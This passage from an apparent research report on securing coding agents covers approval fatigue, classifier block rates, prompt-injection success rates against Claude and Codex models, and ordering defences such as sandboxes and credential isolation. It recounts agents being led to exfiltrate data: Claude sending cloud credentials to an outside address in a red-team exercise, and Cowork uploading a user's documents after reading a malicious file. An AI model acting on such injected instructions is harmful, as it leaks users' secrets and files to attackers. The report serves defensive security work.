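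Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a practice environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic also published the results while making the classifier the default. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without habit or fatigue.

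Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that many users had permanently allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing any command.

People do pay attention to some of an agent's questions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, though they may often have disliked the approach rather than seen a danger. Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Asking people to make a few important decisions seems to use their attention better than asking them to approve a long series of commands.

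NVIDIA adds that a harness should never save an approval for an action that breaks the sandbox's limits, since an attacker could exploit the saved approval later. The reasoning is sound, but the rule produces more approval prompts, so it is practical only if such actions are rare.

### Making the model harder to mislead

Current models resist many injections. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the classifier, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they weren't tailored to any of the models tested.

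Attackers succeed more often when they can keep trying. On another benchmark, Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but 5% to 6% succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The company concludes that protection in the model "can't stand alone".

A model can also do harm when nothing it reads shows signs of an attack. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that asked Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee submitted the prompt, Claude had no conflict with the user's wishes to detect. Limiting network access or storing the credentials where Claude couldn't reach them would have prevented the leak.

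Some routes, such as GitSpawn and planted tests, don't depend on misleading the model at all.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Limits on the agent's environment apply regardless of why it misbehaves, and they reduce the need to ask for permission. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%.

These limits can also fail. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses. A malicious file led the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. The filter allowed any use of an approved address. Anthropic observes that its established isolation software worked, while the filter it had written itself failed. ZTAC and CompGuard are also new, specially written software, so a team that adopted either would be taking a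 similar risk.

The other drawback is that the agent can do less. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which more flexible agents give attackers more ways in. ZTAC's failed workflows show that the reverse also holds, since restricting an agent for security can stop it from completing its work.

### An order for a coding workspace

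The evidence supports starting with a sandbox around every command the agent runs that limits writes to the workspace and network access to approved addresses. In Commey's test, this blocked ten attacks that an allowlist had missed, without blocking any of the sample work. Several products already include such a sandbox, so most of the work is switching it on and finding out which tools it doesn't cover. The team should also put credentials where the agent can't read them. NVIDIA lists this as recommended, not mandatory, but the 24 successful thefts in Anthropic's exercise are a good reason to do it early.

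Files that start code outside the sandbox should come next, since the command sandbox stopped none of the handoffs. The agent's own settings are the easiest to lock, and editor tasks and Git's internal files are probably almost as easy. Virtual environments are harder, as one of ZTAC's failed workflows shows. Commey concludes that the only way to tell whether a change to a build script or test is harmful is to review it.

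Approval prompts can then cover the few actions that remain. CompGuard showed no prompts in 200 ordinary tasks, because it reserves them for changes that could persist or spread. Even with few prompts, a team shouldn't rely on one person's approval alone to prevent a disaster. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had much time to get tired.

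Model resistance is hard to place in this sequence because no published test compares it with a sandbox on the same attacks. Commey's scripts start from a model that has already failed, while the injection tests on Claude and Codex don't include handoffs to other programs. The studies therefore support using both defences, but don't show which reduces more risk. Choosing a more resistant model or switching on a classifier may take a minute, so a team can do it on the first day.

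Separate permissions for each agent or tool can reasonably wait, because they require changes to the harness and the evidence comes from small tests. A team that already divides its work among sub-agents might try them sooner, because successful attacks fell from 33 to three in CapScope's test. A team's own MATRA scores may also change the order. If the agent runs on a disposable machine with no credentials but its code goes straight into a public release, the build and release files need protection before the network does.
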